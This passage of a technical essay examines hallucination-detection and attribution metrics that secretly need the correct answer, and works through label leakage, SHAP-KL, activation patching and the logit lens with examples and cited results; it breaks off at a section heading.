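# Interpretability metrics that need the correct answer: hidden dependence on ground truth in attribution and grounding scores

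## What a metric may know when a system is in use

Interpretability metrics are numbers that researchers compute from a machine-learning model's activations, its attention weights, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. One hoped-for use is error detection. As a language model answers a question, a program reads these internals and computes a score that should be high when the answer is bad. A bank or a hospital could then hold back high-scoring answers until a person has checked them.

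Computing some of these scores requires knowing the correct answer, or which passage, graph path or image region supports it. This requirement is easy to overlook in a laboratory, because the dataset includes the answers. A bank using the model can't compute these scores, because it is asking the model for an answer it doesn't have.

### The setting

Researchers call the bad answers hallucinations, but they use the word in different senses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". In its example, three popular models were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model given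 the same prompt sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D. In the broad sense, a hallucination is any output that is false or that the supplied material does not support.

That material often comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The technique suits obscure facts and events after the model's training, according to *Context-Efficient Retrieval with Factual Decomposition* (2025). Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give a banking example in which a model puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% while the retrieved central-bank data show 5.00%. Such an answer fails on grounding, the degree to which an output is based on the supplied context or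 image. Retrieval does not guarantee grounding, and *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists stale, irrelevant, incomplete and badly ranked documents among the reasons.

Attribution divides responsibility for an output among inputs, context passages or internal components. A method might assign 70% of the responsibility for the answer "5.00%" to the central-bank page and the rest to the wording of the question. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the model's final hidden state to predict whether the model had answered correctly.

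The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a random bad answer above a random good one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Semantic entropy, proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across repeated samples. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, which means a bad answer had higher entropy than a good one about four times in five.

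### Three uses of the gold answer

The gold answer is the answer that a dataset records as correct. Every study of a detector needs gold answers to establish which outputs were bad. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and used the language model GPT-4o-mini to grade the responses. GPT-4o-mini received the question, the acceptable answers, any known wrong answers and the response, and labeled the response correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The detectors score a response using inputs such as sampled responses, token probabilities and hidden states, and none of them takes the acceptable answers as an input.

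Some detectors also need gold answers for fitting. A probe, for example, is trained on labeled cases, but it can then score a new answer from the model's hidden state even when no one knows the correct answer. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained averaged 0.687, against 0.790 for semantic entropy. It was less accurate when its training questions came from other datasets, but it could still score answers.

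The trouble starts when the gold answer goes into the formula for the score of a new case. Write x for the input together with any retrieved material, ŷ for the output, h for the model's internals and y* for the gold answer. Write E* for the gold evidence: the passage, graph path or image region that annotators or a script, knowing the answer, marked as supporting it. A deployable metric has the form

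s(x, ŷ, h)

and an answer-dependent metric has the form

s(x, ŷ, h, y*, E*)

where at least one of the last two arguments makes a difference to the value. A probe's fitted weights do not move it into the second class. They depend on the gold answers of old cases, and y* is the gold answer of this one. Retrieved documents do not move it either, because they belong to x. A running system has whatever its search returned, and lacks only the mark on the passage that matters.

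*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for question answering. A dataset supplies the correct, or "gold", answer along with the question and its context, but a system in use has only the question and context. The paper compares several methods for classifying whether a context holds enough information to answer the question, using 115 hand-labeled cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example and no gold answers, was right in 93.0% of cases. An entailment model that checks whether the context supports the gold answer was right in 82.6%, and a text search for the gold answer in 80.9%. The researchers had labeled the contexts without using the gold answers, so having the answer did not amount to having the label. A metric can therefore need the correct answer without being more accurate for it, which makes needing the answer a separate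 fault from having an inflated score.

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), what is legitimate depends on the time of prediction, the target population and the intended use case. The same guide says label leakage occurs when the predictors contain the target, a deterministic proxy for it, or information from after the outcome. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives the example of a model that can't be deployed because it relies on manually written notes that nobody will write once the model is in use.

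Much data leakage is milder than a metric's dependence on the correct answer, y*. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) covers mistakes such as rescaling the data or selecting features with the test set included. Fixing such a mistake still leaves a working classifier, perhaps with a worse score. An answer-dependent metric cannot be computed without y* unless someone finds a substitute for it.

### Sydney and Canberra

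Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", having given "Sydney" a probability of 0.55, "Canberra" 0.30 and everything else 0.15. Someone who doesn't know the capital can still find the 0.55 by looking up the word the model produced. The 0.30 would be more revealing, because it shows that the model gave the correct answer substantial probability, but looking it up requires knowing that the correct answer is "Canberra".

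The 0.30 was in the model all along. The full list of probabilities is part of h, and a running system with access to it can print the list, including the entry for Canberra. But the list doesn't show which row is correct. It also has rows for Melbourne and Perth, and picking the right one is the problem the user wanted solved. A metric can therefore use only internals and still be impossible to compute in a running system, because choosing which internal to read requires the gold answer.

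Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured the Canberra quantity on real models. One answer can begin in several ways, so they add up the probabilities of all the first tokens (words or word-pieces) that could open the correct answer:

P_mass(c*) = Σ P(v | Q), summed over every v in S

Q is the question, c* is the correct answer, and S is the set of first tokens of all the names the dataset accepts for c*. In one case the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", about half in total, but produced "Mos", which had 0.312.

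This sum predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.816 and 0.935 across nine instruction-tuned models on short questions. In a separate run on 500 sentence-length answers from a single model, the probability of the token the model produced had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62. It is unsurprising that the sum scored higher, but the two runs differ too much to subtract one figure from the other.

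On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct option did better still, at 0.974 to 0.999 for the instruction-tuned models. This may be because that probability can by itself determine whether the model answered correctly. Suppose four options share all the probability and the model chooses the most probable one. The model is right if the correct option has more than 0.5, and wrong if it has less than 0.25, because some other option must then have more. The probability leaves the outcome uncertain only between those two values.

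### An AUROC worked by hand

The extreme case is a score that measures how much the output differs from the gold answer. Here it is on four invented cases, next to one minus the probability of the output, which anyone could compute.

| Question | Output | Gold answer | Label | 1 − similarity to gold answer | 1 − probability of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra | bad | 0.60 | 0.45 |
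| Author of *Hamlet* | Marlowe | Shakespeare | bad | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Capital of France | Paris, France | Paris | good | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Largest planet | Jupiter | Jupiter | good | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Two bad and two good answers make four pairs of one bad and one good answer. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the bad answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. On dissimilarity to the gold answer, the bad answers score 0.60 and 0.50 and the good ones score 0.10 and 0.00. The bad answer scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1.0. On the improbability of the output, the bad answers score 0.60 (Marlowe) and 0.45 (Sydney) and the good ones score 0.05 and 0.50. The bad answer scores higher in every pair except Sydney's 0.45 against 0.50, so the AUROC is 0.75.

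The 0.75 is informative, but the AUROC of 1.0 is not, because its label and score both came from comparing the output with the gold answer. The score didn't use the model's internals, so random answers would also have scored 1.0, provided that some were right and some wrong.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) use a thought experiment to describe the same limit in *Verify when Uncertain*. Their detector compares a model's answers with those of a second model, the verifier. If the verifier always returned the truth and the comparison were well calibrated, the average agreement would be the probability that the answer is correct. In practice, the verifier is another fallible language model, which makes the detector less accurate. But a running system can call the verifier, so it is one possible substitute for y*.

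The sum that Yeom and colleagues compute falls somewhere between the two columns of the table. The dataset's list of accepted names is used both to compute the sum and to grade the answer, which counts as wrong if it contains none of them. But the sum covers only the first token, and a model can start with "Adam" when the answer is Adam Smith and then continue with "Levine". Such cases are one reason why the AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is 0.816 rather than 1.0.

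### Diagnostics and detectors

Yeom and colleagues had good reason to use the correct answer, since they wanted to know whether a model that answers wrongly had the correct answer available, and this can't be measured without it. They found that in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from instruction-tuned models, depending on the model, at least 0.2 of the probability lay on the correct answer, and that this share grew with model size. They call the sum "an analytical probe, not a deployable detector", and note that any practical use would have to infer the set of names from context. The sum is an offline diagnostic, which means a measurement made on labeled data to study a model, with no claim that it can run when the system is in use.

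One study can include both a diagnostic that needs the correct answer and a deployable score that doesn't. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models and trained a probe to score any candidate answer. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, a measure similar to AUROC within a single question. Computing that share requires the gold answer, but the probe can score a candidate without it, and its training questions were separate from the test questions. The models' measured knowledge was on average 40% greater, in relative terms, with the probe than with scores based on output probabilities. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every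 wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

In the same study, choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest improved on the model's default answer by 12% in relative terms. A further 40% improvement was possible, but only if the candidates included correct answers that the model never sampled. The researchers could add those by hand from the dataset, but a user without the correct answers could not.

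A score's dependence on the correct answer is hidden when someone presents the score as a detector and doesn't state that it needs the answer, or denies it. Whether a score needs the answer has to be checked in its formula, because neither its AUROC nor the type of method reveals it. Pesaranghader and Li tabulate which kinds of detection require ground truth, and enter "No" for monitoring internal states. That is right for a trained probe that reads the hidden state behind the model's own output, but would be wrong for the sum of probabilities on the correct answer, which is also an internal metric. They enter "Yes" for a method that checks reasoning against answers, citing training and evaluation, but a method can need ground truth for both and still score a new case without it.

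Some papers state whether their metrics use the correct answer, so readers don't have to work it out. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, states that "No online or offline feature reads a gold field". The study also corrupted the gold answers in its data and recomputed the features, which changed by 0.0.

A formula without y* can still depend on the gold answer through its other arguments. The input x contains the gold answer if a benchmark writes it into the prompt. The internal states h depend on it if the experimenter feeds the model the gold answer and then reads the internals (teacher forcing). Every attribution also needs a target, the output it explains, and an experimenter who picks the true label as the target has already used the gold answer.

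## Attribution computed for the true label

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for how much it raised or lowered a model's output. A classifier has one output per class, so most attribution methods take a class as an argument. The attribution e(x, c) is a list of these numbers for class c, one per feature of the input x. The class can be the model's own prediction ŷ, which anyone running the model can obtain, or the true label y*, which makes the attribution answer-dependent. For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, so the choice is between the token it produced and the correct one.

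Tutorials for the Captum software library differ in which class they explain. Captum's *CIFAR TorchVision Interpret* passes the dataset's label as the target. In its example, the model classifies an image of a plane as a ship with a probability of 0.67. The tutorial therefore prints "Predicted: ship" above heatmaps that explain the score for "plane". A PyTorch tutorial instead uses Captum to explain the model's top class, so its code, unlike the first tutorial's, would run on an unlabeled photograph.

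### Where the class enters

Integrated gradients starts from a reference input, such as an all-zero image, and moves to the real input in small steps. At each step it computes how sensitive the probability of class c is to each pixel. It then averages each pixel's sensitivities over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional image networks, computes how sensitive the same probability is to each channel of an intermediate layer. It then sums the channels, weighted by these sensitivities, and keeps only the positive values.

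SHAP and LIME hide parts of the input at random and record the probability of c each time. They then fit a weight to each part, so that the weights of the visible parts add up to roughly the recorded change in probability. They differ in how much each pattern of hidden parts counts in the fit. SHAP's way of counting them produces Shapley values, which measure a part's average contribution when it is added to subsets of the other parts. All four methods use the probability of c, so a different c generally gives a different heatmap.

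Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call an attribution method class-dependent if its explanation e(x, c) of an input x differs for at least two classes c. A class-independent method has the form e(x). An explanation of the predicted class, e(x, ŷ), also counts as class-independent because the model computes ŷ from x, which makes e(x, ŷ) a function of x alone. It may still favor one class.

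Reports of attribution results can leave the choice of c unstated. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) organize the field around five choices that determine an attribution, including the reference input and the meaning of a missing feature, and argue that studies should report them. The five do not include the class, which appears in their notation as the "target class" whose score the method explains. A study could therefore report all five without revealing whether c was the true label.

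### The inclusion curve

Jethani and colleagues grade an attribution without a human-drawn heatmap. They keep only the top n% of features, hide the rest and measure how well a model still predicts the label. An ordinary classifier is unreliable on partly hidden inputs because it wasn't trained on them, so they train a second model, the surrogate, on inputs with random parts hidden. A perfect surrogate would output F(y | x_s), the true probability of label y given the visible features x_s.

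The score is the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the true label. Zero is perfect and more negative is worse. Plotting the average score as n goes from 0 to 100 gives the inclusion curve, and the area under it is

iAUC = E[log p_surr(y | x_top(n, e))]

where the average runs over labeled cases and over n drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and x_top(n, e) is the top n% of features according to e. In the experiments, they computed the curve at 13 values of n and joined the points with straight lines.

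This formula appropriately uses the true label for grading. It is a problem if e also receives the label, because the label then influences which features are chosen for the surrogate to predict it from.

Three lemmas in the paper describe what can follow. Lemma 1 says that, for some class-dependent method, some data distribution F and some n,

E[log F(y | x_top(n, e(x, y)))] > E[log F(y | x)]

The inequality means that part of the input predicts the label better than the whole input does. The researchers call this label leakage. By Lemma 2, no class-independent method e(x) can satisfy it on any distribution. The proof uses the data processing inequality, the information theory result that no computation on x can add information about y that x lacked.

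Lemma 3 concerns the predicted label. For some method e(x, ŷ), some input x and some n,

F(y = ŷ | x_top(n, e(x, ŷ))) > F(y = ŷ | x)

so the selected features make the predicted class look more probable than the full input does. Lemmas 1 and 3 show only that such methods exist. Whether SHAP or Grad-CAM behaves this way on real data is a matter for experiment.

### Two features worked by hand

Suppose a label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two binary features each match it 80% of the time, independently given the label. If we see only one feature, the label matches it with probability 0.80. If we see both and they agree, the label matches them with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If they disagree, each label has probability 0.50.

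| Features matching the true label | How often | Probability of the true label from both features | From one, chosen knowing the label | From one, chosen without the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.941 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 or 0.20, equally often |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.059 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With natural logarithms, the expected log-likelihoods are:

- both features: 0.64 ln 0.941 + 0.32 ln 0.50 + 0.04 ln 0.059 = −0.039 − 0.222 − 0.113 ≈ −0.37
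- one feature, chosen knowing the label: 0.96 ln 0.80 + 0.04 ln 0.20 = −0.214 − 0.064 ≈ −0.28
- one feature, chosen without the label and with ties broken at random: 0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.20 ln 0.20 = −0.179 − 0.322 ≈ −0.50

As in Lemma 1, one feature does better than two, and the advantage comes entirely from the middle row, where the features disagree. Someone who knows the label can show only the feature that matches it. Without the label, no selection rule can do better than chance in that row, because each feature is equally likely to be the right one. In a clinical example from Jethani and colleagues, a discharge summary says that a patient "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

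The same numbers illustrate Lemma 3. Suppose the features disagree, the model breaks the tie by predicting 1, and the explanation shows only the feature equal to 1. That feature alone gives the prediction a probability of 0.80, but the full input gives it 0.50. If the features agree, one of them still gives 0.80, and the full input gives 0.94. The prediction is right 80% of the time overall, so the explanation is accurate on average and leaks nothing about the true label. But a doctor would see the same 0.80 whether the full input gives the prediction a probability of 0.94 or 0.50.

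### SHAP-KL: Shapley values without a class

A method that doesn't choose a class has to consider all the labels at once. Jethani and colleagues call a class-independent method distribution-aware if it measures how far hiding features moves the whole distribution of labels and prefers selections that move it little. They prove that, given a perfect surrogate and no access to the true label, the attribution with the highest iAUC is distribution-aware and minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction from the full input and the prediction from the selected features. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two sets of probabilities, weighted by the first, and is zero only when they are identical.

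SHAP-KL is their adaptation of SHAP to this idea. The surrogate first predicts the probabilities of all the labels from the full input x. The program then hides everything outside a subset s of the features, runs the surrogate again and gives the subset the value

v(s) = −D_KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_s))

A subset that reproduces the full prediction has a value of zero, and any other has a negative value. The attribution of feature i is its Shapley value, the average of v(s with i) − v(s) over subsets that lack i, with every subset size counting equally. Trying every subset would take too long, so the program samples some and finds the attributions by least squares, as SHAP does. Like a probe, SHAP-KL needs labels only for training, so it is deployable.

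In the two-feature example, suppose the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. With both features or neither, each label has a probability of 0.50, so v is 0 for the pair and for the empty subset. Either feature alone gives one label a probability of 0.80 and the other 0.20, so v is −0.22. Adding the first feature to the empty subset lowers v by 0.22, and adding it to the second feature raises v by 0.22, so its average contribution is 0. The second feature also gets 0. Ordinary Shapley values for the probability of class 1 would be +0.30 and −0.30, and for class 0 the signs would be reversed. The ordinary ranking therefore depends on which class someone supplies, while SHAP-KL ranks the two features equally.

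If both features are 1, SHAP-KL gives each about 0.23. These attributions sum to about 0.47, which is the divergence between the prediction from both features and the 50–50 prediction from none. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) proves that the attributions always add up this way.

The researchers also trained a network, FastSHAP-KL, to output these values directly. After 77 minutes of training, it explained 2,163 heart recordings in about one second, compared with 144 minutes for SHAP-KL.

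### Heart recordings, retinal images and discharge notes

Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on three medical tasks: detecting a conduction fault called right bundle branch block in heart recordings, grading diabetic eye disease in retinal images, and predicting from discharge notes whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Seven of the methods were class-dependent, including the four described above and SHAP-S, which is SHAP with the surrogate in place of the original model. The other three methods were SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X, an earlier method that trains a network to select a small subset of features. The researchers did not evaluate Grad-CAM or REAL-X on the notes, because Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network and REAL-X failed to train there.

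On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent methods' inclusion curves rose above the line for the full input when the methods received the true label. On CIFAR-10, a further dataset of everyday images, the curve for SHAP-S with the true label rose above the line, but the curve for SHAP-KL did not.

A curve above the line doesn't prove leakage, because Lemma 1 is about true probabilities and the surrogate only estimates them, perhaps better from fewer features. Jethani and colleagues raise this problem and use Lemma 2 to gauge its size. In theory, a distribution-aware method cannot rise above the line, so any excess must be surrogate error. FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on the retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on the notes, but by less than the class-dependent methods did. Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main reason the class-dependent methods rose above the line.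 This is reasonable but not conclusive, since the methods select different features and the surrogate may be worse on some selections than on others.

The retinal result is the weakest of the three. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) cites it as a case where estimation error let partial inputs outscore the full one. Ranganath is an author of both papers. The makeup of the test set may have contributed to the error. About 73.5% of the images in the whole collection were of normal eyes, but the test set had equal numbers of all five grades, so a surrogate fitted to the original mix would give normal eyes too much probability.

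In the next comparison, the seven class-dependent methods used the predicted label, which a running system would have. The table shows each method's iAUC. For comparison, the last row shows the score from ignoring the input and guessing each label at its frequency.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
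| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |
| Guessing by frequency | −0.27 | −1.61 | −0.69 |

A distribution-aware method came first on the heart recordings and on the retinal images, though REAL-X's lead over Grad-CAM was only 0.001. LIME and SHAP-S came first on the notes. SHAP-KL did worse than at least one ordinary method on every dataset, in some cases by less than the margin of error. SHAP-S differs from SHAP-KL only in explaining the probability of one class. SHAP-KL did better than SHAP-S on the recordings and the retinal images, much better on CIFAR-10 (−1.008 against −1.461), and slightly worse on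 the notes. Half of the methods did worse than guessing on the retinal images, which is another reason to distrust the surrogate there.

The losses don't contradict the theorem about iAUC, because SHAP-KL doesn't maximize iAUC. It averages over all subsets of features, while the inclusion curve uses only nested subsets, where the top 1% of features is part of the top 5%. Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over class-dependent methods that use the true label. They find neither clearly better when the class-dependent methods use the predicted label, and suggest plotting the inclusion curve for the model in question.

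### True and predicted class side by side

Some papers on image models report results for both labels. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, compared attribution methods for vision transformers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They hid image regions in order of relevance, recorded the model's accuracy and computed the area under the accuracy curve. Hiding the least relevant regions first should do little harm, so a high area is good. Hiding the most relevant first should do a lot, so a low area is good. These are some of their results for the ViT-B/16 model:

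| Method | Least relevant first: predicted class | Least relevant first: true class | Most relevant first: predicted class | Most relevant first: true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 44.36 | 44.36 | 23.03 | 23.03 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.01 | 45.26 | 36.52 | 22.86 |
| CheferCAM | 47.91 | 49.28 | 18.66 | 17.70 |
| LeGrad | 50.24 | 52.27 | 15.06 | 13.97 |

Rollout combines attention weights across layers and does not take a class as input, so it is a control. Its scores are the same in the predicted-class and true-class columns, which means that the test did not change and the other differences come from the heatmaps. Grad-CAM is far worse than rollout on both tests when it uses the predicted class, but slightly better on both when it uses the true class. The class used therefore affects which method a reader would choose, and only the predicted-class scores are based on heatmaps that a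 running system could produce.

Apart from Grad-CAM's change of 13 points, no result across the four model sizes moved by more than about two points. But all five class-dependent methods improved with the true class, on both tests and for every model. Bousselham and colleagues had expected this. When the model has misclassified an image, a heatmap for the true class favors the regions that support the right answer, and hiding the other regions first may correct the mistake.

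Pairs of columns like these do not always isolate the effect of the label. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) tests a method that attributes an image model's output partly to the positions of its patches. When the least relevant regions were hidden first, the method scored 54.97 for the predicted class and 50.17 for the true class, where higher is better. When the most relevant regions were hidden first, it scored 9.92 and 9.24, where lower is better. The true class therefore looks worse on the first test and better on the second. Both differences would be expected if the score counts how often the model outputs the class in question. Before anything is hidden, the model's output always matches its own prediction but not always the true label, so the true-class curve starts lower. The comparison includes no method with class-independent heatmaps, which could separate this effect from a change in the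 heatmaps.

### Information in the choice of features

A method that doesn't use the label doesn't need the gold answer, but its score can still be inflated because the choice of features can carry information that the features themselves do not. Lemma 2 only rules out a class-independent explanation beating the full input on average.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which two independent features are each 0 or 1 and the label is their sum. A selector that never receives the label shows only the first feature if both are 1, only the second if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. Anyone who knows this rule can always work out the label, although the selector never shows more than one feature.

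Their definition of label leakage is stricter than the one in *Don't be fooled*. A selector leaks if, given the selected values, knowing that it selected them changes the probability of the label. They prove that to avoid leaking information about the label or the hidden features, the probability of each selection must depend only on the selected values, and they found no existing method that guarantees this. Their own method reveals features in steps and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed.

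*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had already shown an extreme case. When one network selects features and a second learns alongside it to predict from them, the first can encode the label in its selection. On handwritten digits, the second network could reach over 90% accuracy from a single black background pixel, because the pixel's position stood for the digit. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the result to a wider range of problems and shows that two such methods, L2X and INVASE, can still leak the label in them.

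REAL-X is a remedy proposed in the 2021 work. It uses a surrogate trained separately on random selections, so the surrogate cannot learn the selector's code. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, with colors on the left and photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The color determined which of the two photographs set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the deciding photograph and left out the color, so a user would not learn why that photograph, rather than the other, determined the label.

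This matters for iAUC, which also relies on a surrogate trained on random selections. With such a surrogate, explanations like REAL-X's scored −0.41, while always showing the bottom-right photograph scored −0.61. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, a score that subtracts a penalty for information that the choice of patches carries beyond their contents. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with −0.87 for explanations like REAL-X's and −0.61 for the fixed choice. The same problem occurs with text. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), ten-token explanations of movie reviews, built to encode the model's prediction, reached 83.7% accuracy on a surrogate test, above the cutoff meant to expose them.

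### When one class is the right target

Jethani and colleagues also defend class-specific explanations, using the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a species of bacteria from growing. A chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule raise the predicted probability that it stops growth, and an explanation of the whole distribution would be less useful. The chemist can pass "stops growth" as the class c for every molecule, regardless of the model's prediction or the true label. Because c is always the same, it reveals nothing about any particular molecule, and the attribution can be computed without a gold answer.

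The explanation still covers only one class, so Jethani and colleagues advise users of class-dependent methods to look at the explanations for all the other classes too, though they doubt people will have the patience. iAUC does not suit the chemist's purpose either, because it gives high scores to features that recover the whole distribution of labels. Jethani and colleagues leave open how best to evaluate an explanation of a single class.

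## Tracing the correct answer inside a language model

Researchers often follow a single token, usually the first token of the correct answer, to find out where a language model stores a fact or why it fails to state one. Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward network (or MLP), which transforms the information at each word. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these logits into probabilities.

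Knowledge neurons, activation patching and the logit lens are three ways of studying this process. Like the attribution methods for classifiers, they need a target, which in most published work is the correct answer y*.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, wanted to find where a model stores a fact. They gave BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and looked for neurons in its feed-forward networks that raise the probability of "Dublin". For a neuron w, let

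P(v) = p(y* | x, w = v)

be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at v. The neuron's score is an integrated gradient:

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt. The formula depends on the correct answer through P, the probability the model gives that answer. Because the formula varies only one neuron's activation, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in the correct answer's probability when the neuron is switched off.

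Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts for a fact, about four per fact. Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop is weak evidence because the formula selects neurons for nearly the same effect. A better test measured the neurons' activations on sentences from the web. The average was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject.

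The comparison method in the study ranked neurons by their activation alone, which requires no answer. Switching off the neurons it found lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5%, and facts about different relations had about half of these neurons in common. Putting the model's own answer into P instead would let the formula work in a running system, but it would then find the neurons that support that answer, whether it is right (Dublin) or wrong (Cork).

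### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which components of a model cause a behavior. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", while a program saves its activations. In the second, the model processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the program replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the first run. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

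The usual measure is the logit difference,

LD(r, r′) = logit(r) − logit(r′)

where r is the correct answer to the clean prompt (Paris) and r′ is the correct answer to the corrupted one (Rome). The patching effect is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The formula therefore contains two gold answers, one for each prompt. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5/7, or 50%.

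Even when the correct answer is known, a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the example, a patch that made all tokens equally likely would bring LD to 0 and score 3/7, or 43%, without restoring any information about Paris. They recommend checking the two logits separately, but they still trust the logit difference most, partly because it cancels out components that raise both answers equally.

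Zhang and Nanda also test a measure that doesn't require specifying an answer. They compute the KL divergence between the clean run's probabilities for all tokens and those of another run, and define the patching effect as how much the patch reduces it. This measures how far the patch restores the model's output on the clean prompt, correct or not. GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of their factual prompts correctly, and on the rest the KL measure would count restoring a wrong answer as a success. Heimersheim and Nanda add that it also picks up variation unrelated to the task.

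### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer. If h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and W is the matrix that produces the logits, then

p_ℓ(v) = softmax(W · Norm(h_ℓ))_v

is the probability that the model would give token v if it stopped at layer ℓ. The whole list of probabilities is available without an answer. The gold answer enters when someone sets v = y* and plots p_ℓ(y*), or the rank of y* in the list, from layer to layer.

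The logit lens originally needed no target token. *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that introduced it, showed the top guess at each layer and marked where it matched the model's final guess. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early layer's guess continued the word as "autoreceptor", before later layers' guesses changed to "autoregressive". Other uses also need no target token. *TriLens* (2026), for example, uses the entropy of the whole list of token probabilities.

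Tracing the correct token through a model's layers can reveal information that is missing from the final output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes showed that the models' internals contained information about the count, but later layers increasingly suppressed the correct number, and the last MLP alone removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability. A one-line program can supply y* for this task, so the trace could run on any new word, but anyone with that program would not need the model to count the letters.

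The logit lens is hard to interpret at early layers, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns against trusting its top predictions there. A common remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to predict the model's final state or output. This training doesn't require gold answers, but they are still needed to plot the correct token afterward.

### Three studies of wrong answers

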